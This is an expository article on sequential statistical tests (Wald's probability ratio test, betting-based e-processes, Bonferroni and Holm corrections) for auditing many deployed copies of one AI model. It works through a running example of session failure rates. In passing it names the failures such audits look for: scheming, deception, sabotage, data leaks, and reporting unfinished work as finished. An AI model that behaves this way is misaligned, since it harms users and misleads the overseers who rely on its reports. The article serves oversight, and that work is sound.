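# Sequential tests with familywise error control for auditing many deployed copies of one AI model

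## What is a fleet audit trying to decide, and what counts as an error?

A fleet audit is a statistical check on an AI model that runs as many copies at once. The auditor takes sessions from the copies, where a session is one conversation or one task the model carries out as an agent. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each session as a failure or not. A failure might be leaking a customer's data or reporting unfinished work as finished. The auditor then decides whether the model, or some part of the fleet, fails too often.

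The statistical tools come from sequential analysis, in which the sample size is not fixed in advance. Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University developed it during the Second World War for industrial quality control, where an inspector who tests items one at a time wants to stop as soon as the verdict is clear. An auditor of AI systems also wants to stop early, because sessions cost money to run and score, and a bad model keeps doing damage during the audit. Testing twenty copies gives the auditor twenty chances to be wrong, unless the copies are effectively identical and can be treated as one system observed twenty times.

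### How one model becomes many copies

A trained language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who loads the file on a second computer has a second copy. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging file from a frozen original and run exactly the same software (statement recorded in Willison, 2024). The room for copies is growing fast, as capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Copies can also direct other copies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, describes one instance of Claude sending instructions to others that work as its subagents.

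Copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently. The businesses that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, usually write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives along with the user's messages. This can give the model a persona, restrict what it does by default, or permit things it would otherwise decline. In *How to Count AIs*, a legal article on which AI to hold responsible for a harm, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that whoever copies an agent has to choose whether to copy the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far.

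*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* draws finer distinctions. Two actions may come from the same weights, or only from the same pretraining run, the long first stage of training that produces a model developers can fine-tune into several different ones. They may share a context (the text the model is working from), the internal activations computed from that text, or a memory bank that several processes can read. They may also share a reward or a role during training.

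These kinds of sameness affect an audit in two different ways. Common weights, prompts and tools make it plausible that copies fail at the same *rate*, so evidence about one copy can count as evidence about another. According to the same post, problems such as scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims of its own, are more correlated across models with a shared training history. A common context or memory makes individual *sessions* dependent on each other. One bad note in a shared memory could cause fifty sessions to fail, and those fifty failures would be closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

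In ordinary use, the second problem is smaller than it might be. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) observes that different instances have separate contexts and no shared memory, and that many exist only long enough to finish a subtask. But an instance that lasts for one subtask yields only one session, which is too little to form a record. So the "copy" in a fleet audit has to be a longer-lived deployed instance with its own settings, under which a record of sessions accumulates.

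### A failure probability, relative to what?

Let X equal 1 if the judge scores a session as a failure and 0 if not. The behavioural parameter, p, is the probability that X = 1 for a session drawn at random from a stated population of sessions. Because p is defined by both the population and the judge, changing either can change p even if the model's weights stay the same.

What counts as an error depends first on the judge's criteria. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose customer-service prompt forbids any discussion of current weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake a remark for a forecast of delays. A judge who scores sessions against the airline's instructions will mark a helpful comment about a storm as a failure, while a judge who looks only for harmful content will let it pass. The same transcripts then give two values of p, and which one is correct depends on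 what the audit is meant to decide.

The choice of population matters at least as much. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The wider figure is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample, and some pairs of models that differ significantly on the benchmark do not differ significantly on the wider measure. An audit of deployed copies nearly always concerns the wider quantity, which is how often a copy fails across all sessions of the relevant kind rather than in the, say, 500 that the auditor read.

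A single p can also hide very different patterns of failure. NIST reports two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, and the variation lay more between questions. When judging whether logical statements are valid, they were less consistent when given the same question again. In a fleet, copies with the same weights can have different values of p because their users ask about different subjects. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) includes an experiment with simulated models that are weak in chemistry, particularly at higher education levels. To use invented numbers, if advanced chemistry made up 2% of all sessions and the model failed half of those and no others, p would be 1% over the whole population. It might be close to 50% for a copy that serves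 a chemistry department and practically zero for a copy in a law firm.

The failure rate is therefore a property of the model and its setting together. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to its training data, the examples and rewards of later training, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment. Copies in a fleet share the same training, but their prompts and environments can differ.

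### Three arrangements

The scored sessions from one copy, in order, form a stream, so K copies give K streams, with parameters p_1, ..., p_K. For each stream, the null hypothesis is that its parameter is at or below a tolerable rate p0, and the alternative is that it is at or above an unacceptable rate p1. Song and Fellouris (2016), in *Asymptotically optimal, sequential, multiple testing procedures with prior information*, use the standard terms, calling a stream a *signal* if the alternative holds, which in an audit means the copy's rate is unacceptable, and *noise* if the null holds.

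How hard the problem is depends on what the auditor may assume about the K parameters.

(a) **All copies have the same parameter.** The audit tests one hypothesis about one unknown number, and the verdict covers the whole fleet. This assumption is reasonable when every copy has the same weights, prompt and tools, and a load balancer sends users to copies at random.

(b) **An unknown subset of the copies shares a bad value, and the rest share a good one.** For example, a faulty system prompt might have gone out to only some servers. The auditor doesn't know either rate and also has to say which copies are affected. With 20 copies, there are 2²⁰ possible subsets, a little over a million. Xing, Chaudhuri and Chen (2025) study this case in *Signal Detection under Composite Hypotheses with Identical Distributions*. Their typical example is an abrupt event that moves some streams from a common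 normal state to a common abnormal one.

(c) **Each copy may have its own value.** This would happen if twenty operators each used a different prompt and served a different kind of customer. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) covers this general setting, in which the streams may even measure different kinds of things.

Arrangement (a) is a special case of (b), and (b) of (c), so a procedure whose error guarantees hold under (c) keeps them under all three. The reason to make stronger assumptions is that they can shorten the test. Xing and colleagues work through an example with ten streams of normally distributed data, five of them signals. When the test uses the fact that the signals share one mean and the noises another, evidence against the nearest wrong answer accumulates at 0.417 per round of observations, measured by the average log likelihood ratio (how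 strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another). Without that assumption the rate is 0.18, so for very small error probabilities the test needs about 2.3 times as many observations. In a symmetric simulation by Song and Fellouris, knowing exactly how many streams were signals also shortened the test, roughly halving the expected number of observations.

A stronger assumption carries a greater risk of being false. An auditor who adopts (a) when (c) is true will quickly reach a confident conclusion about an average that may not describe any copy in the fleet.

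### False alarms and misses

A sequential audit consists of a rule for when to stop and a rule for what to declare. The number of observations at which the auditor stops, T, must be a *stopping time*, meaning that the decision to stop after n observations may depend only on the sessions scored so far. Since T is random, statisticians judge a procedure by its expected sample size, the average of T, which depends on the true parameters. Song and Fellouris, like Xing and colleagues, sample all streams together and count observations *per stream*, so an audit of 20 copies that stops at T = 500 has used 10,000 sessions. Bartroff and Song instead let the auditor stop sampling a stream once they have reached a verdict on it.

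Let A be the set of copies that really are signals and D the set that the auditor declares to be signals. The auditor can go wrong by putting a good copy in D or by leaving a bad one out. The familywise error rates are the probabilities of doing so at least once:

- type I (some false alarm): P(D contains a copy that is not in A) ≤ α
- type II (some miss): P(A contains a copy that is not in D) ≤ β

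The two bounds have to hold whichever copies are bad, since the auditor does not know A beforehand. "At least once" is a strict standard, under which one false alarm counts the same as ten. One softer standard limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the copies declared bad. The familywise standard suits an audit in which each verdict has its own consequences, for instance when an operator has to take a copy offline if it is declared bad.

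If a copy's rate lies between p0 and p1, neither verdict counts as an error. Bartroff and Song illustrate their method with the same kind of gap, testing a success probability of at most 0.4 against one of at least 0.6. The auditor chooses the gap according to which differences in rate matter, and a narrower gap requires more sessions. An audit may also run out of budget before it reaches a verdict. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* allows for this by testing two opposed null hypotheses. Rejecting one means that the auditor has detected a failure mode, and rejecting the other means that the system passes. If neither is rejected, the audit is inconclusive.

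An auditor needs to control errors across the whole family of tests because the chance of a false alarm can grow with the number of copies tested. Suppose that 20 copies are all fine, and the auditor tests each one separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the records are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the auditor has about a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one copy. Lowering the chance of a false alarm to 1% per test still leaves an 18% chance of at least one. If the records are dependent, the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% per test could be as low as 5%, if the false alarms all occur together, or in principle as high as 100%, if no two ever do.

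### Which claims belong to the family?

Under arrangement (a), the number of copies does not affect this calculation. There is one parameter and one claim, so an auditor who treats all the sessions as a single stream (a pooled test) has only one opportunity for a false alarm, whether the fleet has 20 copies or 20,000. But an auditor who runs 20 separate tests at 5% on independent records, and condemns the fleet if any test raises an alarm, again has a 64% chance of a false alarm, even though all 20 tests concern the same parameter.

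Other sources of multiplicity remain under (a). An audit that looks for deception, data leaks, sabotage, flattery and unauthorised purchases involves five claims about each model. With four model versions there are twenty claims, and the arithmetic is the same as for twenty copies. Clinical trials have long had this problem, because one trial often tracks several outcomes, or endpoints, in the same patients. Bartroff and Song cite the Women's Health Initiative, a large American prevention study that dropped its cardiovascular and cancer endpoints for hormone therapy in 2002 and 2005 but kept following participants for dementia. A fleet audit can likewise reach a decision on data leaks early and keep scoring the same copies for deception.

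Versions are the less obvious case. Arbel and colleagues ask when an agent that receives new weights, a modified prompt and fresh context stops being the original agent. An auditor can instead ask whether an update could plausibly have changed p. If so, the sessions before and after it bear on different hypotheses, and both hypotheses belong in the family if the auditor means to report on both.

Auditors most easily forget to count the claims they examined but did not report. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) warn in *Measurement Under Selection* that when auditors examine many explanations of where a model's errors concentrate, the strongest pattern may be due to chance. Their procedure starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the examples, such as whether the input is long, and shuffles the labels to learn how big a difference chance alone can produce. A pattern that clears the resulting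 threshold must then hold up on separate examples. Likewise, if an auditor slices the fleet's sessions in fifty ways and reports the worst slice, the family of claims has fifty members, and the auditor should write them down before the first session comes in.

### The running example

To compare the procedures, we apply them all to the same example, a fleet of 20 copies. The tolerable failure rate p0 is 0.1% of sessions, and the unacceptable rate p1 is 1%. The auditor accepts a 1% chance of any false alarm and a 1% chance of any miss. These are the error rates of a single test under (a), and familywise error rates across all 20 verdicts under (b) and (c).

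A naive audit shows how demanding this is. Suppose the auditor reads 100 sessions from each of 20 copies, 2,000 in total, and flags every copy with at least one failure. A copy at the unacceptable rate has a 37% chance of getting through 100 sessions without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰), so if five copies are at that rate, the auditor has about a 90% chance of missing at least one of them. If all 20 copies are exactly at the tolerable rate, the auditor still has an 86% chance of flagging at least one.

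## How does Wald's sequential test reach a verdict on one copy?

For one copy from the running example, we assume that sessions are independent, the failure probability p is constant, and the judge makes no mistakes. The auditor wants to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with at most a 1% chance of error in either direction, while reading as few sessions as possible. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives the standard rule for this problem, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

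### A running score with two boundaries

After each session, the auditor computes the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the whole record would be at a failure rate of 1% than at 0.1%. A failure is ten times as probable at the higher rate (0.01 against 0.001), so each failure multiplies the ratio by 10. A clean session is slightly less probable at the higher rate (0.99 against 0.999), so it multiplies the ratio by 0.991.

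Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. The log likelihood ratio S starts at zero, and after any number of sessions

S = 2.30 × (number of failures) − 0.00905 × (number of clean sessions).

About 254 clean sessions cancel one failure. The auditor chooses two numbers, A below 1 and B above 1, and keeps sampling while S lies between log A and log B. If S reaches log B, the auditor raises an alarm and declares the rate unacceptable. If S falls to log A, the auditor clears the copy.

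*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains why the boundaries limit the error rates. The test raises an alarm only when the record is at least B times as probable at the 1% rate as at the 0.1% rate. Adding up the probabilities of all records that end in an alarm shows that the total chance of an alarm at 1% is at least B times the total chance at 0.1%. If α′ is the actual chance of a false alarm and β′ is the actual chance of a miss, then 1 − β′ ≥ Bα′. The same argument at the other boundary gives β′ ≤ A(1 − α′). The argument requires the test to stop eventually, and the notes prove that it does by showing that the chance of still sampling after n sessions shrinks geometrically with n.

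If the auditor sets B = 100 and A = 1/100, both error rates are at most 1%. Wald recommended B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α), which here gives 99 and 1/99. These values come from treating the two inequalities as equations, and their guarantee is slightly weaker. According to *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024), the sum of the two error rates stays within α + β, but one of the two can exceed its own limit. The choice hardly matters in this example. The boundaries for S are ±4.605 with the first pair of values and ±4.595 with Wald's, and a copy with no failures needs 509 sessions to pass with the first pair and 508 with Wald's.

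With Wald's values, the whole test fits in a small table, which the auditor could write out before the first session.

| Failures so far | Alarm if clean sessions number at most | Clear once clean sessions reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 508 |
| 1 | never | 763 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,017 |
| 3 | 255 | 1,272 |
| 4 | 509 | 1,526 |

On a graph of failures against clean sessions, these limits are two parallel lines, and the auditor keeps sampling while the record stays between them. A single failure never triggers an alarm, and two do so only if both occur within the first three sessions, so in practice an alarm takes at least three failures.

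### How many sessions it takes

The expected sample size follows from Wald's identity. Let Z be the amount that one session adds to S, and T the number of sessions at which the test stops. The identity is

E[S at stopping] = E[T] × E[Z].

This would be obvious if T were fixed. It also holds when T depends on the data, because the auditor decides whether to run session j before seeing its result. Session j therefore contributes E[Z] on average whenever it takes place, and summing over all j gives E[Z] times the expected number of sessions.

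At the 1% rate, E[Z] = 0.01 × 2.30 − 0.99 × 0.00905, or about 0.0141 per session. This is the information rate, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. If S stops exactly on a boundary, a bad copy ends at +4.595 in 99% of audits and at −4.595 in the other 1%, for an average of 4.50. Dividing 4.50 by 0.0141 gives an expected sample size of about 320 sessions. At the 0.1% rate, S falls by an average of 0.0067 per session, and the expected sample size is about 670 sessions.

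A good copy takes twice as long to judge because each clean session adds only a little evidence in its favour. Three failures can be enough to reject a copy in an afternoon, whereas clearing one takes at least 508 clean sessions. A copy exactly at the tolerable failure rate has about a 60% chance of getting through those 508 sessions without a failure. If it fails in any of them, the auditor has to read at least 764 sessions in total to clear it.

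A test with a fixed sample size needs about 1,160 sessions to meet the same two error limits, and it flags the copy if five or more sessions fail. The sequential test saves nearly three quarters of the 1,160 sessions if the copy is bad and over 40% if it is good.

### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that, for this exact problem, the SPRT has the smallest expected number of observations under both hypotheses among all tests whose two error rates are no larger than its own. A test in this group whose boundaries move closer together as the audit goes on therefore can't need fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. Nor can a test in this group reach alarms sooner on average by taking longer over clearances.

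If each session and each kind of error carries a penalty, another session is worthwhile only when it is expected to reduce the penalty from errors by more than it adds. Because sessions are independent and there is no deadline, the record so far affects what may happen next only through the current likelihood ratio. The decision to continue therefore depends on that ratio and not on how many sessions have been run, so the boundaries stay fixed.

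Proving this idea took advanced mathematics, but in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality*, Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) give an elementary argument for a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. They draw a grid with heads on one axis and tails on the other, and describe any strategy by colouring each point "stop and say heads-biased", "stop and say tails-biased" or "toss again". They then change an arbitrary colouring in small steps until it has two parallel stopping lines. Apart from an arbitrarily small increase at the start, no step increases a weighted total of error probabilities and expected tosses. The audit table also has two parallel stopping lines, but their slope is different because one failure offsets 254 clean sessions rather than one.

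The theorem assumes that each of the two hypotheses specifies a single exact rate and that the observations are independent and identically distributed. For dependent data, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, report that the SPRT is still nearly optimal as the error rates approach zero, provided that the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough. The theorem concerns only the average audit length at the two specified rates. It does not limit how long a single audit can run, and it does not cover copies with other rates.

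### When one failure jumps over the boundary

The figures of 320 and 670 assumed that S stops exactly on a boundary. This is nearly true at the lower boundary, because S falls in steps of 0.009. It is badly wrong at the upper boundary, because each failure raises S by 2.30, half the distance from zero to the boundary. Two failures nearly always leave S a little short, and the third carries it well past. The excess is called overshoot.

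Working through the table path by path gives the true values. For a copy at 1%, S ends on average about 0.94 above the upper boundary when there is an alarm, and the expected sample size is about 390 sessions instead of 320. For a copy at 0.1%, the expected sample size hardly changes, at about 675, because that audit usually ends at the lower boundary. The miss rate is almost exactly 1%, but the false alarm rate is only about 0.45%. The test is therefore stricter than the 1% false alarm rate the auditor asked for, and it takes longer to catch a bad copy.

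This also affects how the optimality theorem applies. With boundaries at 99 and 1/99, the SPRT is the best test among those with a false alarm rate of 0.45% or less, but not among all those with a rate of up to 1%, which the auditor would have accepted. Fischer and Ramdas complain that people use Wald's approximate boundaries very often, and name two R packages that apply them.

Wald also derived a lower bound on the expected number of sessions for any sequential test with given error rates. With both error rates at 1%, the bound is exactly the 320 and 670 sessions above. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that the gap between the SPRT's expected number of sessions and this bound measures how much the overshoot varies. General bounds on overshoot are not much help to an auditor looking for rare failures. The best-known one, by the statistician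 Gary Lorden, limits the average overshoot at the 1% rate to 3.77, but no single failure can carry S more than 2.30 past the boundary.

The auditor can fix this by calculating the error rates directly, which is easy with yes/no data, and moving the boundary. If the auditor raises the alarm at a likelihood ratio of 50 instead of 99, the false alarm rate is about 0.96%, still within the limit. The expected sample size for a bad copy falls from about 390 sessions to about 335, close to the theoretical minimum.

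### Rates the auditor did not name

Real copies need not fail at exactly 0.1% or 1%, but the two error guarantees extend to every rate at or below p0 and every rate at or above p1. Raising p can only add failures to the record and so increase S. A copy below 0.1% is therefore less likely to cause a false alarm than one at 0.1%, and a copy above 1% is less likely to pass than one at 1%. Audits of copies outside this range are also usually shorter. For example, the test flags a copy that fails in 5% of its sessions at its third failure, which comes after about 60 sessions on average.

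Statisticians call the gap between the two rates the indifference zone, because neither verdict counts as an error there. The test takes longest in this zone. At a rate of about 0.39%, the gains from failures and the losses from clean sessions cancel on average, so S tends neither to rise nor to fall. The expected sample size at that rate is about 1,200 sessions, slightly more than the fixed-size test would use, and the auditor raises an alarm about 46% of the time.

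This gets worse as the error limits get stricter. Reducing both limits from 1% to 0.01% doubles the height of the boundaries. At the two named rates, the expected size also roughly doubles, because S moves steadily towards its boundary. At rates in the middle, where S reaches a boundary only by chance, it roughly quadruples. An auditor who divides the error allowance among many copies will face these increases.

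The Kiefer-Weiss problem, named after the two statisticians who posed it in 1957, is to find the test that minimises the largest expected sample size over all rates. Solving it exactly takes heavy computing even for yes/no data, according to *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021). The improvement over the SPRT can be modest. For rates of 0.3 and 0.5 with 5% error limits, *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) computes a plan that never takes more than 150 observations and has a maximum expected sample size of 45.2. The maximum is 50.8 for an SPRT with boundaries adjusted to give the same error rates, and 56.9 for one with Wald's approximate boundaries. Here, correcting the boundaries for overshoot lowers the maximum about as much as then replacing the SPRT does.

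Lorden found a simpler alternative called the 2-SPRT. The auditor picks a rate in the middle of the zone and runs two tests side by side, one comparing it with p0 and the other with p1. As soon as the data favour the middle rate strongly enough over one of these outer rates, the auditor rejects that outer rate and accepts the other. The two boundaries now slope towards each other and meet, so the audit has a maximum length. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that in Lorden's calculations for normally distributed data, this test was over 99% as efficient as the exact optimum.

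An auditor can also keep Wald's test and set a maximum number of sessions, calling the audit inconclusive if S is still between the boundaries at that point. This can't increase either error rate, because it only replaces some verdicts with no verdict.

### The likelihood ratio as a bet

We can also explain why the test limits false alarms in terms of betting, and this explanation leads to a more flexible kind of test. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%. Each session then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10 with probability 0.001 and by 0.991 with probability 0.999, so the average multiplier is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets everything on each session at fair odds. If the true rate is below 0.1%, the odds are against the gambler.

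Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, build a general theory of testing on this picture. Their central object is the e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 no matter when one stops. The likelihood ratio above is an e-process for the null hypothesis that p is at most 0.1%. A large value is evidence against that hypothesis, because a gambler is unlikely to get rich from bets that are fair or unfavorable.

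Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, makes "unlikely" precise. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching £100, or after N sessions at the latest. Since no bet is better than fair, the average final amount is at most the starting £1. The final amount is never negative, and it is at least £100 whenever the gambler has reached £100, so the chance of reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100. This bound holds for every N, so it also holds with no time limit.

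Overshoot appears again here, as the part of the gambler's money above £100. de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn the inequality into an equation by keeping track of everything that the short proof throws away. For a likelihood ratio that the auditor may follow for ever, and that dwindles to nothing when the null hypothesis is true, the equation reduces to

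1 = 100 × (chance of ever reaching 100) + (expected overshoot, counted as zero if the ratio never gets there).

In the running example, the two terms are about 0.45 and 0.55, so more than half of the gambler's average pound consists of winnings beyond the target, which don't help the auditor.

Fischer and Ramdas put these wasted winnings to use. Suppose the gambler has £50 and another failure would raise that to £500, when £100 is enough for an alarm. The gambler can accept a payout of £100 instead and in return lose less if the session is clean. With these odds, a clean session then costs 0.1% of the stake instead of 0.9%, and the bet is still fair. Fischer and Ramdas call this boosting and prove that a boosted one-sided test never stops later than the original. In their simulations with normally distributed data, boosting saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the sample.

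The size of the bets also affects how fast evidence accumulates. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) applies betting to audits of machine-learning systems. It multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λZ after each observation, where Z is a measured deviation from the intended behaviour and λ is the size of the bet. If Z = X − 0.001, where X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean session, a λ of about 9 gives exactly the likelihood ratio above. The paper's algorithm adjusts λ as data come in, which suits an auditor who doesn't know what to expect, but it keeps λ between −1/2 and 1/2. With that limit, evidence against a copy that fails in 1% of sessions accumulates at no more than 0.0036 per session, about a quarter of the likelihood ratio's rate. When failures are rare, the auditor therefore gathers evidence much faster by betting on a named rate.

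### Betting on an unknown rate

Betting on the wrong rate can also slow the test or make it miss an excessive rate. If the true rate is 5%, a gambler who bets on 1% gains evidence at 0.107 per session, compared with 0.148 for one who bets on 5%. If the true rate is 0.2%, twice the tolerable rate, the gambler who bets on 1% loses money on average and will probably never raise an alarm.

In the plug-in method, the gambler handles this by betting, at each session, on an estimate of p from the earlier sessions. Each bet is still fair if p is 0.1%, because the gambler chooses it before seeing the result, so Ville's inequality still applies. Fischer and Ramdas note that the method also keeps its guarantee for every rate below 0.1%, provided the estimate never drops below 0.1%. Without that floor, the gambler could lose the whole stake by using the share of failures so far as the estimate. After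 fifty sessions without a failure, that estimate is zero, so the gambler bets everything on the next session being clean, and the first failure reduces the stake to zero permanently. Ramdas and colleagues recommend smoothing the estimate slightly to prevent this.

The auditor can also split the money at the start, betting half on a rate of 1% and half on a rate of 5%. The total is then always at least half of what either bet alone would have produced. Its natural log is therefore at most 0.69 lower than with the better bet alone, a difference that takes about five sessions to make up if the true rate is 5%.

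Small differences take many sessions to detect with any betting method. Even a gambler who knew that the true rate was 0.2%, betting against a null hypothesis of 0.1%, would need about 12,000 sessions on average to turn £1 into £100.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a related family, generalised likelihood ratio tests, which compare p0 and p1 with whichever rate fits the whole record best. These tests come close to the smallest possible expected sample size at every rate, including those in the indifference zone, as the error limits shrink towards zero. But because they use the same sessions to choose the rate and to measure the evidence for it, they are not a fair bet. The auditor therefore can't rely on Ville's inequality and has to work out the boundaries separately.

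### Stopping at any time, and what a pass means

A one-sided betting test raises an alarm if the e-process reaches 100 and otherwise continues. The auditor doesn't have to commit to a stopping rule in advance. The audit can stop because the money ran out, a transcript looked alarming, or for no reason at all, and it can resume next month from the evidence already accumulated. With an ordinary fixed-sample test, looking at the results and then deciding whether to collect more data inflates the false alarm rate. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey in which 56% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted to this practice.

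The one-sided test can't reach a verdict that the copy is acceptable. If an adaptive e-process stands at 0.02 after 3,000 sessions, the gambler has lost money, perhaps because the copy is fine or perhaps because the bets were poor. A rule that ends the test at some low value doesn't increase the risk of false alarms, but it may let bad copies through.

To clear a copy, the auditor needs a second bet, this time against the hypothesis that p is 1% or more. The natural choice is the inverse of the first likelihood ratio, which grows by about 0.9% with every clean session and falls by nine tenths with every failure. After 509 clean sessions it reaches 100, and the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the copy is unacceptable. Wald's test with boundaries at 100 and 1/100 is the same as running these two bets side by side until one of them reaches 100. The adaptive auditing procedure with two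 opposed null hypotheses, from the previous section, has the same structure.

An auditor who wants to report more than a verdict can place a bet against every possible rate and list the rates not yet rejected. With 99% probability, this range, called a confidence sequence, contains the true rate at every moment of the audit, so the auditor can also stop at any time with this method.

Such a range is useful alongside a pass, because a pass means only that the auditor has rejected a rate of 1% or more, not that the rate is 0.1% or less. In the running example, a copy that fails in 0.5% of its sessions, five times the tolerable rate, still has about a 28% chance of passing Wald's test. That pass doesn't count as an error, because 0.5% lies in the indifference zone. If passing such a copy would matter in practice, the auditor should have set p1 lower and accepted a longer audit.

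## How are false alarms limited when every copy is tested separately?

If each of the 20 copies may have its own failure rate, as in arrangement (c), the auditor needs 20 verdicts, and the familywise limits apply to all of them together. The simplest way to meet the limits is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error allowance equally among the copies. The auditor runs Wald's test on each copy with a limit of 1%/20 = 0.05% on each kind of error. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false alarm in the fleet is at most 20 × 0.05% = 1%. The same limit applies to misses.

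Stricter limits widen the boundaries, so the score S now has to reach 7.6 in either direction instead of 4.6. A copy without failures passes after 840 sessions rather than 508, and each failure still adds about 254 sessions. A copy exactly at the tolerable rate takes about 1,130 sessions on average, so clearing a sound fleet takes about 22,600 sessions. A copy at the unacceptable rate takes about 600 sessions, and the auditor can't flag it before its fourth failure.

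The cost per copy rises slowly with the size of the fleet, because the boundary depends on the logarithm of the number of copies. Doubling the fleet raises the boundary by 0.69, which adds about 100 sessions for each sound copy. With 20,000 copies the boundary is 14.5, and a sound copy takes about 2,150 sessions, less than twice as many as in a fleet of 20. (The total, of course, is then 43 million.)

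The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary, partly because of overshoot. In a fleet where every copy is exactly at the tolerable rate, the actual chance of a false alarm is only about 0.5%, below the allowed level. The correction also keeps dividing the allowed chance among all 20 copies after the auditor has flagged some of them. If those flags were right, fewer than 20 false alarms are possible, and the remaining copies could share the full allowed chance.

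### Loosening the boundaries as verdicts come in

In 1979 the statistician Sture Holm built this idea into a test for samples of fixed size. Bartroff and Song's sequential Holm procedure extends the test to sequential data and limits misses as well as false alarms.

1. Sample every undecided copy, one session at a time, until at least one score reaches the current alarm boundary or the current clearance boundary.
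2. Rank the undecided copies by score.
3. If the highest score has reached the alarm boundary, flag that copy. Then compare the next highest score with the slightly lower boundary that applies after one more flag, and go on down the ranking until a copy falls short.
4. Do the same from the bottom of the ranking for clearances.
5. Go back to sampling whatever copies remain, with the new boundaries.

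In the running example, the alarm boundary after r flags is approximately log((20 − r)/0.01). It starts at 7.60, drops to 7.55 after one flag, and would be 4.61 for the last copy if the auditor had flagged all the others. The clearance boundary loosens in the same way with each copy cleared, and flags and clearances don't affect each other's boundaries.

Bartroff and Song illustrate the steps with three streams of yes/no data, testing a success probability of 0.4 against 0.6 in each. They allow 25% for each kind of error to keep the example short. Each success raises a stream's score by 0.41 and each failure lowers it by the same amount. The three alarm boundaries are 1.93, 1.53 and 0.86. In one case, the scores after seven observations are 2.03, 2.03 and 1.22. The first score has to pass 1.93, the next only 1.53 and the last only 0.86, so the procedure rejects all three null hypotheses at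 once. Under Bonferroni, the stream at 1.22 would have had to continue.

In a sound fleet, clearing some copies saves sessions by lowering the requirement for the rest. Typically, eight or nine of the 20 copies get through their first 840 sessions without a failure and pass together, which lowers the requirement for the others from 7.6 to about 7.0. Later clearances lower it further, and the whole audit takes about a tenth fewer sessions than with Bonferroni. Bartroff and Song found savings of 5% to 10% over Bonferroni in simulations with 20 streams.

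The error limits still hold when the boundaries are relaxed in response to the data. To see why, suppose that five of the 20 copies are bad, and consider the first time the procedure clears a bad copy. Before that, it can have cleared at most the 15 good copies. The clearance boundary can therefore have loosened by at most 15 steps, to the level at which a single bad copy has at most a 1%/5 = 0.2% chance of passing. Adding this up over the five bad copies, the chance of clearing any of them is at most 1%. The same calculation works for any number of bad copies, and for false alarms.

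This proof only adds probabilities, so it doesn't require the copies' records to be independent of each other, as multiplying probabilities would. Both familywise limits would hold even if two copies had identical records. In simulations by Bartroff and Song, the error rates also stayed within their limits when correlations between streams were as strong as 0.8, positive or negative. The proof does require each copy's own test to keep to its limits, and dependence between sessions *within* a record can prevent that, as a later section explains.

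A companion paper, *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (Bartroff and Song, 2013), shows that any sequential procedure controls the familywise false alarm rate if it meets two conditions. First, having already flagged more copies must never make it harder for the procedure to flag another. Second, if the procedure had flagged exactly the bad copies, its chance of ever going on to flag a good one must be within the limit. A sequential form of closed testing, which the section on fleet-wide alarms covers, meets both conditions.

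According to the same paper, the auditor may accept an undecided null hypothesis at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm. This matters because operators retire copies during audits. The auditor can stop sampling a retired copy, as long as nobody takes the absence of a flag to mean the copy was cleared, because the limit on misses doesn't cover tests stopped this way.

### Stopping all the copies at once

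The procedures so far stop testing each copy once it has a verdict. An auditor may prefer to stop testing all copies together, for instance if one testing rig sends the same batch of tasks to every copy, or if a regulator wants one report on one date. Under the *intersection rule*, which De and Baron proposed in 2012, the auditor keeps sampling every copy until all the scores are outside the boundaries at the same time, then flags the copies with positive scores and clears the rest. The Bonferroni boundaries also guarantee the error limits under this rule.

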